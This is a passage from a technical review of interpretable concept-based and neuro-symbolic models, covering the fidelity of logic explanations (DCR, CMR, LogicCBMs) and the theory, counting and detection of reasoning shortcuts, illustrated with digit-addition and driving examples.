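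Such models belong to a wider family called *Logic Explained Networks*. An early member, the ψ network, is heavily pruned so that a formula can describe each of its units, but this reduces its accuracy. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) describes the family's explanations as truth tables built from a fully trained model. The main test of these explanations is therefore *fidelity*.

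### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is how often the formula gives the same label as the network, whether or not that label is right. Barbiero and colleagues measured it on unseen data in four tasks: whether a patient in intensive care recovers (MIMIC-II), whether a country is an electoral democracy (V-Dem), whether a handwritten digit is odd or even (MNIST), and which of 200 species a bird belongs to (CUB).

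| Task | Accuracy of the entropy-based network | Fidelity of its formulas | Fidelity for the ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.1% | 79.1% | 51.6% |
| V-Dem | 94.5% | 90.9% | 69.7% |
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.6% | 65.7% |
| CUB | 93.0% | 99.9% | 77.3% |

Fidelity exceeds 90% on every dataset but MIMIC-II. In the digit task, the entropy-based network was the only model whose formulas matched the correct definition, in which a digit is odd if it is exactly one of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. On MIMIC-II, however, the formula and the network disagree for about one patient in five, and a doctor who reads the formula in those cases gets a reason for the opposite prediction.

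The average doesn't identify these cases, but a user can find them by evaluating the formula on the patient's concept values and comparing the result with the network's output. If the two differ, the formula cannot be the reason for the prediction, and even if they agree, it may not be. Suppose "red light" and "stop line" are both concepts and always occur together. A formula that uses the stop line then has perfect fidelity to a network that uses only the light. By fidelity alone, two models with the same outputs are equivalent, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found in many other tests. The relevance scores reduce this problem somewhat, because the formula can only contain concepts with large weights in the network.

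Fidelity is even less informative for a formula that explains a single image. The procedure builds that formula from the image's own row in the truth table, so it automatically agrees with the network on that image. It remains open whether other images with the same row get the same label. High fidelity is also easier to reach for rare classes. If agreement is counted separately for each of 200 equally common species, a formula that rejected every image would agree with a perfect classifier 99.5% of the time.

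Barbiero and colleagues also trained the network five times on different parts of the data and measured how often the same concepts reappeared in the formulas. This consistency was 100% for the digits but only 46% for the democracies, 36% for the birds and 29% for the patients. When consistency is low, a formula describes one particular network and shouldn't be taken as a discovery about birds or patients. It may still be faithful to that network, since the retrained networks may have used different concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that this line of work doesn't check whether the concept probabilities carry extra information about the label.

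### A rule written for each image

Executing the learned rules is meant to remove the difference between the formula and what the network computes. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) presents the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), in which neural networks generate a rule for each image and the model evaluates that rule to get the label.

DCR represents every concept in two ways. One is a truth value c between 0 and 1. The other is an embedding, a list of numbers that have no individual meaning but can hold more detail about the image. For each class, two small networks take the embedding of a concept as input. The first outputs the concept's polarity p, which is 1 if the rule should contain the concept as it stands and 0 if the rule should negate it. The second outputs its relevance r, which is 1 if the concept belongs in the rule and 0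 if it doesn't. DCR then computes

ŷ = min over all concepts i of max(1 − r_i, ℓ_i),

where ℓ_i = min(max(1 − p_i, c_i), max(1 − c_i, p_i)).

The term ℓ_i equals c_i when the polarity is 1, and 1 − c_i when it is 0. An irrelevant concept contributes a 1, which cannot lower the minimum. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with a banana:

| Concept | Truth value c | Polarity p | Relevance r | Contribution |
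|---|---|---|---|---|
| soft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimum is 1, so DCR outputs "banana, because it is yellow and not round". With less certain truth values of 0.2 for "round" and 0.7 for "yellow", the result would be the minimum of 1, 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.7. This final step does not use the embeddings.

In the harder tasks, DCR outperformed interpretable models such as decision trees by up to about 25% on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a model's scores separate the classes. When adding two handwritten digits, it reached 97.4% accuracy without being given the rules of addition or labels for the digits. Among systems given the rules, DeepProbLog reached 97.2% and the best reached 98.0%. DCR also recovered correct rules, such as that a sum of 17 requires a 9 and an 8. The rule it prints is a rounded version of the one it evaluates, but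 in the simple tasks where Barbiero and colleagues compared them, the two versions gave different labels in at most 0.02% of cases.

This is much better than the fidelity of extracted formulas. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that DCR gives the user "full knowledge and control over the concept-to-task decision-making process". That conclusion is too strong, because it holds for how DCR evaluates a rule but not for how it chooses one.

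### Same concepts, different rule

Two images might both show a red light and no pedestrian, so that both have the concept values (1, 0). For the first image, the model might generate the rule "stop if there is a red light", evaluate it and stop. For the second, it might generate "stop if there is a pedestrian", evaluate it and drive on. The model did execute both rules, and changing the concepts by hand confirms this, since removing the red light in the first case gives "go" and adding a pedestrian in the second gives "stop". But the concept values are identical, so they cannot explain why the car stopped in only one case. The difference comes from the networks that chose the rules, which may have responded to something neither explanation includes, such as a police officer waving cars through or a wet road.

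In DCR this can happen because polarity and relevance depend on the embeddings, not the truth values. A class gets a high score only if every relevant concept in its rule matches the image. The rule for a predicted class therefore always repeats some of the image's concept values, so it will seem plausible to anyone who checks it against the image. But the rule does not show that another image with the same concept values would get the same class.

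Some of the errors that Barbiero and colleagues report are of this kind. In a synthetic task called Trigonometry, the correct rules are "class 0 if all three concepts are false" and "class 1 if all three are true". For some test images, the extractor got concepts wrong and output a mix of true and false values, which neither rule covers. DCR then generated new rules. Given (0, 1, 1), it predicted class 1 "because the first concept is false and the other two are true". Given (0, 1, 0), it predicted class 0 and again gave the extractor's values as the reason. Barbiero and colleagues present these rules as a way to trace the errors to the wrong concepts. The rules do show the wrong concept values, but the networks that generated the rules determined whether the prediction was class 0 or class 1.

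An experiment with face photographs from the CelebA dataset supports the same conclusion. Barbiero and colleagues tested models on a set of concepts that only partly overlapped with the set used in training. Models that relied on truth values performed almost at random, while DCR still did well. They attribute this to the embeddings, which hold more information about how the old and new concepts are related. DCR's accuracy here therefore benefits from information that the printed truth values do not contain.

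They also acknowledge that DCR's overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable. To approximate it, they use "or" to join the rules that DCR generated for a class's training images. In the driving example, this could give "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". That formula predicts "stop" for both images, although DCR did not predict it for the second. A more direct check is to group images by their rounded concept values and see whether the predicted label varies within a group. If it does, something other than the rounded concepts affected the decision.

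### Choosing from a fixed rulebook

Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, object that DCR can write a different rule for every image, so nobody can inspect or verify its rules in advance. Their model, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), learns a limited set of rules, the *rulebook*, and a neural *selector* chooses among them for each image. A rule requires each concept to be true, requires it to be false, or ignores it. The probability of a label y is

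P(y) = Σ P(s) × P(rule s is true), summed over all rules s in the rulebook,

where P(s) is the probability that the selector gives to rule s.

The model adds up all the rules, so the most probable rule can contradict its answer, just as the most likely digits in DeepProbLog can contradict the predicted sum. This doesn't happen when the selector is nearly certain of one rule.

A fixed rulebook alone does not stop the selector from producing any label for any image, whatever the concepts are. Debot and colleagues prove this with three rules: "always y", "y if all concepts are true" and "y if all concepts are false". To predict y, the selector picks the first. To reject y, it picks the second if any concept is false, and the third if all are true. They see this as partly an advantage, since CMR can in principle be as accurate as an unrestricted network, but they concede that with these rules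 "the selector simply becomes a proxy for y".

When Debot and colleagues trained CMR on CelebA with a single concept, "five o'clock shadow", it learned such a rulebook. Its three rules for "black hair" were "always", "if there is a five o'clock shadow" and "if there is no five o'clock shadow". Accuracy stayed high, although a five o'clock shadow is of little use for predicting hair colour. Debot and colleagues agree that these rules are not meaningful, but find that unsurprising with only one concept.

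But the problem persists with twelve concepts. One of the three rules for "male" in that rulebook requires all twelve to be true, including "bald", "blond hair" and "chubby", so in practice it is always false. Another requires only that the person is neither bald nor blond. The third adds a few more absences, such as no five o'clock shadow, no brown hair and no bags under the eyes. A slim, clean-shaven man or woman with black hair in a sharp photograph can satisfy both of these last two rules. CMR can then predict "not male" only if the selector chooses the first rule. The stated reason would be that the person doesn't have all twelve attributes at once, which is true of nearly everyone.

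Debot and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a training term that rewards the selected rule for resembling the image's concept labels. Each concept contributes a factor of 1 if the rule matches the image on it, 0.5 if the rule ignores it, and 0 if the rule contradicts it. With twelve concepts, the rule "always y", which ignores all of them, scores 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002, while a rule that matches the image completely scores 1. This favours informative rules, but only for images that have the label. When the correct answer is "not y", the rule doesn't need to resemble the image, so the model can still select an impossible rule. Debot and colleagues list the lack of explanations for negative predictions as a limitation.

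The remedy is not fully reliable for positive predictions either. In a rulebook for restaurant reviews, one rule for "negative" requires that the food is bad, the service and ambience are not good, and noise is not mentioned. One of the rules for "positive" has the same conditions except the one on ambience, so every review that satisfies the negative rule also satisfies the positive one. These concepts therefore cannot be what distinguishes a positive review from a negative one.

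A more substantial reply is that anyone can read the rulebook before the model is in use and work out how much the selector can change. Take a driving model with just two rules:

| Concepts | "Stop if red light" | "Stop if pedestrian" | Can the selector change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go | no |
| red light only | stop | go | yes |
| pedestrian only | go | stop | yes |
| both | stop | stop | no |

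An auditor can guarantee that this model stops when both concepts are true and drives on when neither is, whatever the selector chooses. Debot and colleagues automate such checks by treating the selector's choice as an unknown and testing whether a property holds for every possible choice. They verified that the twelve-concept model never predicts wavy hair for someone it classifies as bald. DCR offers no comparable guarantee, because it has no finite list of rules to check. These guarantees concern the model's own concepts, so they are of little use if "bald" responds to something other than baldness.

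If the selector receives only the concept predictions and not the image, its choice of rule depends entirely on those predictions. Debot and colleagues used this version to add two digits, with concepts for all ten digits, and it reached 97.3% accuracy. This approach works only if the concepts contain everything the task requires. When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 in a second experiment, they let the selector use information from the images again.

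| Model | Accuracy on sums, all digit concepts | Accuracy on sums, no concepts for 0 and 1 | Accuracy on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| network that receives only concept values | 97.4% | 72.5% | 50.3% |
| DCR | 90.7% | 92.2% | 35.7% |
| CMR | 97.3% | 94.7% | 63.2% |
| network without concepts | 83.3% | 83.3% | 65.3% |

All the concept values in this comparison are rounded. Without the two concepts, the network that depends on concept values alone loses about 25 percentage points, while DCR and CMR lose little or nothing. The missing information must have reached their predictions through the choice of rule. The rulebook contains both "the sum is 3 if one digit is a 3" and "the sum is 4 if one digit is a 3". To choose correctly between them, the selector has to detect whether the other digit is a 0 or a 1, even though neither 0 nor 1 has a concept.

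The model executes the rule "The sum is 4, because one digit is a 3", and the rule is true of the image, but it gives only part of the reason for the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga defends such partial explanations by arguing that human experts also explain their reasoning incompletely. This defence works well for the sums, where the rule at least narrows down the answer, but less well for the impossible rules on CelebA, which explain almost nothing about why the model rejected a label.

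With all ten digit concepts available, Debot and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value. CMR's accuracy rose to 100%, but DCR's rose only from 90.7% to 94.1%. The true digits determine the sum, so DCR's rules must have given the wrong sum for the correct digits in the remaining 6% of cases.

### Logic without a selector

The LogicCBMs of Vemuri and colleagues combine concepts in pairs using logic gates such as "and", "implies" and "exclusive or", and have no selector with access to the image. Each gate is a smooth formula, so the model can be trained by small adjustments. For example, the exclusive or of a and b is a + b − 2ab. Each pair has a unit with a learned weight for each of 16 possible gates, and the unit outputs the largest weighted result. A linear layer then adds up the units' outputs to score each class.

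In this design, two images with the same concept values always get the same scores, so the red-light example cannot arise. The dominant gate can still vary from image to image. Suppose a unit gives "exclusive or" a weight of 0.6 and "or" a weight of 0.4. For the concept values (1, 0), "exclusive or" contributes more to the output. For (1, 1), it gives 0, so the unit's output of 0.4 comes entirely from "or", and an explanation that names only "exclusive or" would wrongly suggest an output of 0. Unlike a change of rule in DCR, this switch depends only on the concept values, so a reader who knows the weights can reproduce it.

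LogicCBMs classified 81.1% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 75.2% for a standard concept bottleneck model. On the image collection CIFAR100, the figures were 68.5% and 55.4%. The concept values are graded, not rounded, so they may carry more information than the concepts' names suggest. A bottleneck model that Vemuri and colleagues trained with rounded concepts reached only 63.6% on CUB.

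One test of whether the learned logic is correct uses scenes generated from known rules, such as "a sphere or a cone, but not both". LogicCBM recovered the rule in all three reported cases and made no errors, while DCR had error rates of 0.4% to 1.7%. DCR also needs longer formulas for such rules, because it has only "and", "or" and "not".

The meaning of the learned logic is less clear for real photographs. One statement the model learned about the grasshopper sparrow is that either its primary colour is grey or its belly is olive, but not both. A class score adds up many such statements, so no single one is the reason for a prediction. Vemuri and colleagues also found that randomly chosen pairs of concepts worked as well as learned ones, which they attribute partly to redundancy among the units. A statement about sparrows may therefore appear in the explanation because of the random pairing,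 and another pairing could give an equally accurate model with different reasons for its predictions.

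## Can a model reason correctly with symbols that mean the wrong thing?

A model that learns its own rule may learn an odd one, but even a correct rule written by experts does not guarantee a true explanation. For example, the driving model's "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians. Researchers had come across reasoning shortcuts of this kind since 2018, beginning with the work on DeepProbLog. Marconato, Teso and colleagues (2023) first studied them systematically in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* and worked out how many a task allows.

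### Counting the shortcuts

The count ignores the images and looks only at what the extractor does to the true concepts. A *remapping* α takes the true concept values c of a scene to the values that the extractor outputs for it. In the intended driving model, α changes nothing. In the faulty one, it turns "pedestrian, no red light" into "red light, no pedestrian". With g again standing for the inference layer, α preserves the label of a scene if

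g(α(c)) = g(c).

The number of shortcuts is the number of remappings that the extractor can learn and that preserve every training label, minus one for the intended remapping:

N = Σ 1[g(α(c)) = g(c) for every c in the training data] − 1, summed over all learnable remappings α.

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Marconato and colleagues list three assumptions behind the formula: the label depends on the image only through the concepts, every image shows unambiguously which concept values are true, and the rule gives exactly one label for each combination of values.

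Two binary concepts, C1 and C2, are enough to work the count out by hand. Suppose the training data contain all four combinations.

| C1 | C2 | 2C1 + C2 | C1 or C2 | C1 xor C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

An unrestricted extractor can map each of the four combinations to any of the four, which gives 4⁴ = 256 possible remappings. To preserve the labels, it must map each combination to one with the same label. If M combinations share a label, they can be remapped in M^M ways, and multiplying these counts across all labels gives the number of label-preserving remappings.

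Under the rule 2C1 + C2, each combination of concept values has its own label, so only the intended remapping preserves the labels and there are no shortcuts. Under "C1 or C2", one combination has the label 0 and three have the label 1. That gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27 remappings that preserve the labels, of which 26 are shortcuts. Exclusive or (xor), which is true when exactly one of the two concepts is true, has two combinations for each label, so it allows 2² × 2² − 1 = 15 shortcuts.

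The "or" rule is the driving rule, with C1 as "red light" and C2 as "pedestrian". The faulty model is one of the 26 shortcuts. Another swaps the two concepts, and a third reports both a red light and a pedestrian whenever either is present. If we add "green light", which the rule ignores, six of the eight combinations mean "stop" and two mean "go", so the number of shortcuts rises to 6⁶ × 2² − 1 = 186,623.

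The number of shortcuts falls sharply if the extractor has a separate reader for each concept, for example one that reads C1 from a left image and one that reads C2 from a right image. Under the "or" rule, the combination (0, 0) has the label 0, so both readers must output 0 for a 0. The label of (1, 0) is 1, and since the right reader outputs 0 here, the left reader must output 1. The same argument applies to the right reader and (0, 1). Both readers are therefore correct, and no shortcut remains.

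For exclusive or, using the same reader on each image separately rules out all but one of the 15 shortcuts. The reader can still swap 0 and 1 throughout. It then reads (0, 1) as (1, 0) and (1, 1) as (0, 0), and the label is right every time.

Traffic lights and pedestrians are hard to read separately in driving data because they appear in the same dashcam image. Somebody would first have to divide the image into a part for each, and doing that correctly already requires telling the two apart.

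The formula covers only *deterministic* shortcuts, in which the extractor always gives the same output for the same true values. An extractor can also split its probability between several readings. Given a pedestrian, for example, it can assign 0.5 to "red light only" and 0.5 to "pedestrian only", both of which lead to "stop". In probabilistic models such as DeepProbLog, every shortcut of this kind is a mixture of deterministic remappings, so a count of zero rules out all shortcuts. In models that use fuzzy logic, whether a count of zero rules them out depends on the choice of fuzzy operators. The deterministic count is the same for all these models, because their inference layers give the same results whenever the concept values are certain.

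### Four factors

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that control the number of reasoning shortcuts: the background knowledge, the coverage of the training data, the loss, and the remappings that the extractor can learn. The task of adding handwritten digits shows the effect of each.

Suppose one network reads each digit image separately, as in DeepProbLog's digit task, and the training data contain every pair of digits, labelled with their sum. Since 0 + 0 = 0, the network has to read a 0 as 0, and since 7 + 7 = 14, it has to read a 7 as 7. The same holds for every other digit, so there are no shortcuts. Now keep the same images but label each pair only with whether the sum is odd or even. The network can replace every digit with any of the five digits of the same parity, or every digit with any of the five of the opposite parity. This allows 2 × 5¹⁰ − 1 = 19,531,249 shortcuts.

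A rule that would otherwise prevent shortcuts can fail to do so when the training set covers too few combinations. Marconato and colleagues consider a training set with only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. In one shortcut, the model reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still gets both sums right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings of the four digits fit the data, and 59 of them are shortcuts. More pictures of a 4 and a 5 would not eliminate any of these, but adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, which leaves five shortcuts. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 eliminates those as well.

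The loss determines which remappings count as optimal. For example, the developers can require a second network to redraw each image from the predicted concepts. This penalises a shortcut that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, because a predicted 4 could then stand for either digit. In the example with two sums, 24 of the 59 shortcuts merge digits in this way. The other 35 get at least two of the four digits wrong but give each a different name, so the second network can still redraw the images.

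The last factor is the extractor. If one unrestricted network sees both images at once, it can misread the digits and still get every sum right in about 5 × 10⁷⁸ ways, even when the training data contains every pair. The simplest of these shortcuts is to report the two digits in the wrong order. Reading the images separately eliminates the shortcuts, so whether the digit task avoids them depends on the extractor's design as well as the logic.

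A model can still learn a shortcut when the task allows only one. Marra and colleagues describe a variant of the digit task in which the model is given three images and the rule that the first two digits add up to the third, but not the sum itself. Reading every image as 0 satisfies this rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. If the training data contain all sums up to 9 and the same network reads all three images, this is the only shortcut, but it is also the easiest function for a network to learn. In the exclusive-or task, swapping 0 and 1 gives the same loss as reading them correctly, so a network whose two output units start out interchangeable is as likely to learn the swap as the correct reading.

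### How wrong the concepts can be

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* that a model can predict the labels perfectly while its concept error has no upper limit. They measure both label error and concept error by log loss, which is −log p when the model gives the correct answer a probability of p. The loss is 0 when p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

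As Marconato and colleagues restate it, the theorem uses a quantity called *knowledge complexity*, the average number of concept combinations that a label rules out:

KC = E[number of combinations incompatible with the label].

In the driving example with two concepts, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out only one. If half the images have the label "stop", KC is 2. The highest possible value is 3, one less than the number of combinations, and a rule reaches it only if each label leaves a single possible combination, as 2C1 + C2 does. If KC is below the maximum and the extractor can learn any function, an extractor can have zero label loss and an arbitrarily large concept loss.

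For a scene with a pedestrian and no red light, for example, the faulty driving model may give the true combination of concepts a probability of 0.001, which is a concept loss of 6.9. If that probability falls to 0.000001, the loss rises to 13.8, but the label "stop" remains practically certain. "Unbounded" therefore refers to the extractor's confidence in its mistakes, not to the share of concepts it gets wrong, which can't exceed 100%. The theorem proves only that such an extractor exists, not how often training produces one.

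Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) reached a positive result by restricting the extractor. In their setting, the input consists of k separate parts, such as k digit images, and the same reader processes each part. The rule also has to be *k-unambiguous*: if all parts have the value a, the label must differ from the one for all parts having the value b, for any two different values a and b. Under these conditions,

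concept error ≤ O(label error^(1/k)) as the label error approaches 0,

where both errors are now simply shares of wrong answers. Addition satisfies the condition, since (0, 0) gives 0 and (1, 1) gives 2. Exclusive or violates it, because both (0, 0) and (1, 1) give 0. In that case, the labels can all be right and the concepts all wrong, which is what the swap of 0 and 1 achieves.

To see where the root comes from, suppose the reader mistakes a 3 for an 8 in one out of ten images. Given two images of a 3, it misreads both as 8s about once in a hundred times, and k-unambiguity ensures that the label is then wrong. So a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10% for two images and around 22% for three, up to a constant factor.

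They also proved that a finite training set is enough if the family of readers contains a perfect one and has limited capacity. The number of examples needed grows roughly with 1/ε^k, where ε is the concept error the developers will tolerate and k is the number of images in each example. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples with two images and sixteen times as many with four. The result still depends on suitable training data. Addition is unambiguous, but the training set with only two sums allowed 59 shortcuts.

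### What happens when the rule changes

A shortcut does not make the predicted labels less accurate as long as the rule and the kinds of scene stay the same. Marconato and colleagues point out that some applications need only accurate predictions that follow the rule, which a model with shortcuts can provide. The shortcut becomes a problem when someone uses the concepts for another purpose.

Suppose a manufacturer installs the trained extractor in an ambulance. Its new rule allows the ambulance to pass a red light in an emergency but still requires it to stop for pedestrians. When a person steps onto the road, the faulty extractor outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian". The ambulance drives on, even though the rule is correct and the inference layer applies it correctly.

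Formal verification can miss this fault too. A verification tool can prove that a model always stops when its concept "pedestrian" is true, but in the faulty model this concept is never true, so the property holds trivially. Errors can also spread to new concepts. If developers retrain the model to recognise stop signs, which also mean "stop", the extractor may classify them as red lights, as it already does with pedestrians.

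Marconato, Teso and colleagues showed that such confusions occur in trained models as well as in theory. Their models reached high accuracy on the labels while using concepts that differed from the intended ones. Some models for BDD-OIA, the dashcam dataset behind the driving example, confused pedestrians with red lights. The 2026 survey cites about ten studies with similar findings and concludes that shortcuts arise naturally in the field's benchmarks, but that their frequency in real applications is difficult to estimate.

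Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released *rsbench*, a collection of arithmetic, visual logic and driving tasks with adjustable difficulty. In every task, the true concepts fully determine the label, so a model that gets the concepts wrong can't be compensating for a gap in the list of concepts. The collection also includes measures of concept quality and a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before training.

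### When the model also learns the rule

In the models discussed so far, the designers supply the rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that also learn the inference layer. Without concept labels, the concepts of such a model have no names, and users have to work out afterwards which is which. A model therefore has the *intended semantics* if its concepts match the true ones except for their order and the names of their values, and its inference layer reverses these changes before applying the true rule. Any other model that fits the training data perfectly is a *joint reasoning shortcut*.

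The count now runs over pairs of a remapping and a learned rule, and it subtracts all pairs with the intended semantics. With two binary concepts, there are eight such pairs, since the concepts can appear in two orders and each can have its values 0 and 1 exchanged or not. Applying the formula to the three rules from the first table gives the following numbers of shortcuts:

| Rule | Rule supplied, unrestricted extractor | Rule supplied, each concept read separately | Rule learned, unrestricted extractor |
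|---|---|---|---|
| 2C1 + C2 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| C1 or C2 | 26 | 0 | 208 |
| C1 xor C2 | 15 | 1 | 160 |

Even 2C1 + C2, which had no shortcuts when the rule was supplied, now has 16. In one of them, the extractor outputs C1 correctly, but its other concept encodes whether C1 and C2 are equal. These two values still determine the label, so the inference layer can learn to compute the label from them. But renaming cannot turn "C1 and C2 are equal" into C2, and an explanation using these concepts would mislead anyone who took them for C1 and C2.

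Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate the problem with the task of predicting whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs of two even digits, pairs of two odd digits, and pairs in which an odd digit comes before an even one. A model can fit all of them by extracting only the parity of each digit, 1 for odd and 0 for even, and subtracting the second value from the first. The result is 0 if the parities match and 1 if an odd digit comes before an even one. For an even digit followed by an odd one, a case missing from the training data, the result is −1, which is the wrong label.

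In experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues found that joint shortcuts severely affected both ordinary and neuro-symbolic bottleneck models. The learned inference layers tended to be much simpler than the true rule, as in the subtraction example. Remedies known to work when the rule is fixed, even combinations of them, often failed when the rule was learned. According to their theory, however, under suitable assumptions a model that fits the data has the intended semantics if there are no deterministic joint shortcuts.

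These results matter for the rule-learning models of the previous section, but how much depends on how they were trained. Training on both concept and class labels restricts the concepts a model can learn more than training on class labels alone. DCR learned to add digits without being given digit labels or the rules of addition, so its 97.4% accuracy on the sums doesn't by itself show that its digit concepts were correct.

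### Finding shortcuts before training

Developers can in principle evaluate the formula for the count before training, because it uses only the rule, the concepts and the combinations in the training data. This is difficult because the number of remappings grows very quickly with the number of concepts. An unrestricted extractor has 256 remappings for two binary concepts, about 16.8 million for three and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for four.

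Countrss estimates the number of remappings without listing them. It represents each remapping as a table of zeros and ones that records which true concept value leads to which predicted value. It then uses a logical formula to express the condition that all labels stay the same, and a solver estimates how many tables satisfy the formula. This estimate is guaranteed to be close to the true number with high probability. To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that the extractor processes each object separately, so its estimate can be far too low for a network that processes the whole scene at once.

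In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) address the simpler question of whether any shortcut exists. They treat each output of the network as a variable and each concept name as a possible value. The rule and the training examples constrain which names can be assigned to which outputs. Their program first confirms that the intended assignment satisfies these constraints, then excludes it and searches for another. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts.

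Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is provably hard in general. The problem is coNP-complete, which means roughly that a shortcut is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can efficiently prove in every case that none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, and no efficient method is known for that either.

Takemura and colleagues show that a task has shortcuts if any two of its concepts can be swapped, as "red light" and "pedestrian" can, but that it can also have shortcuts when no such swap is possible. In their counterexample, three outputs should have the values 0, 1 and 2, and the constraints require each value to be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values violates a constraint. Shifting all three by one gives (1, 2, 0), which satisfies every constraint even though all three values are wrong.

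When the search finds shortcuts, a person can rule them out by correctly naming some of the outputs. Suppose a network distinguishes images of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only information in the data is that the 0 and the 3 add up to 3, as do the 1 and the 2. If each output must have a different name, eight ways of assigning the digits to the outputs fit the data. Two remain once the person identifies the first output as 0, and only the correct one remains once they identify the second as 1.

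In general, with k shortcuts and r names, a person has to answer at least ⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉ questions, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2, so the example uses as few questions as possible. In the worst case, the person has to name every output on which the possible assignments disagree.

Takemura and colleagues applied their check to eight tasks from rsbench. They also tested a greedy repair procedure. It picks any shortcut it has found, fixes the correct name of one output that the shortcut gets wrong, and searches again.

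| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts, names may repeat | Shortcuts, each name used once | Names fixed by greedy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
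| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The first four tasks use handwritten digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use geometric shapes, and the last two concern driving. The program stopped counting at 10,000 and took about half a second or less per task. The only shortcut for MNIST-XOR is the swap of 0 and 1 that the hand count found.

Shortcuts can exist even where the fourth column shows zero. In MNIST-Half, the digits run from 0 to 4, and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gives the right result every time. The column excludes this shortcut only because it gives 2 and 4 the same name. An ordinary extractor can do that, so developers who rely on the zero have to make sure that their model gives each digit a different name.

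The large shortcut counts, by contrast, may be too high. For the four tasks outside the digit family, Takemura and colleagues used between two and eight artificial examples instead of the real training set. Additional examples can only remove shortcuts, so the full BDD-OIA data may well allow fewer. A count of zero would hold for the full data, but a count of 10,000 can't be assumed to.

Fixing one or two names was enough to repair the digits. For Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, greedy repair succeeded only after fixing the name of every output, so a person had supplied all the meanings and the rule had contributed nothing. Finding the smallest sufficient set of names from a given list of candidates is NP-hard, so a better procedure might have needed fewer. Fixing names at random succeeded in 80% of runs on CLE4EVR, after fixing about seven of the eight names, but failed on BDD-OIA.

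It is unclear why greedy repair failed on CLE4EVR and SDD-OIA. Each round fixes another output, so eight rounds should always have been enough for CLE4EVR and 21 for SDD-OIA, well below the limit of 100. Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on SDD-OIA to weak constraints that leave too many possibilities after each round. That might explain slow repair but not failure, so the cause may lie in how they encoded the tasks.

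### Finding shortcuts in a trained model

A shortcut by definition predicts the correct labels for the combinations in the training data, so label accuracy on those combinations can't reveal it. Testing on combinations missing from the training data can help. The shortcut that reads 4 as 3 and 2 as 4 gets both training sums right, but for a 4 and a 2 it gives 7 instead of 6. In the driving example, this test wouldn't reveal the shortcut, because the faulty model makes the correct decision on every combination.

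The model's confidence is also weak evidence that its concepts are correct. If the labels don't determine whether "red light" or "pedestrian" is right, the extractor should ideally give each a probability of 0.5. But most extractors treat the concepts as independent, which makes the probability of "stop" only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Giving either concept a probability of 1 raises the probability of "stop" to 1 and lowers the loss, so training favors a confident choice that the data don't justify. Marconato and colleagues report that neuro-symbolic models tend to be very confident about badly grounded concepts. Some later methods use ensembles to correct this.

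The most direct test compares the predicted concepts with human labels on test images. If the four combinations of red light and pedestrian are equally common, the faulty driving model is right about "red light" 75% of the time, "pedestrian" 50% and the decision 100%. With realistic frequencies, concept accuracy can be misleading. If 2% of the images show a pedestrian, a "pedestrian" concept that is never true is 98% accurate, but it finds none of the pedestrians, so its F1 score is zero.

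A confusion matrix is more informative, because it records how often each true combination leads to each predicted one. For the faulty model, it would show that every scene with a pedestrian ends up as "red light only". The rsbench collection condenses such a matrix into a measure called *concept collapse*:

collapse = 1 − p/m,

where m is the number of true combinations and p is the number of combinations that the model ever predicts. The faulty driving model predicts two of the four, "neither" and "red light only", so its collapse is 0.5. A model that swaps 0 and 1 in the exclusive-or task still predicts all four, so its collapse is zero although every concept is wrong. The measure detects shortcuts that merge concepts but not those that exchange them.

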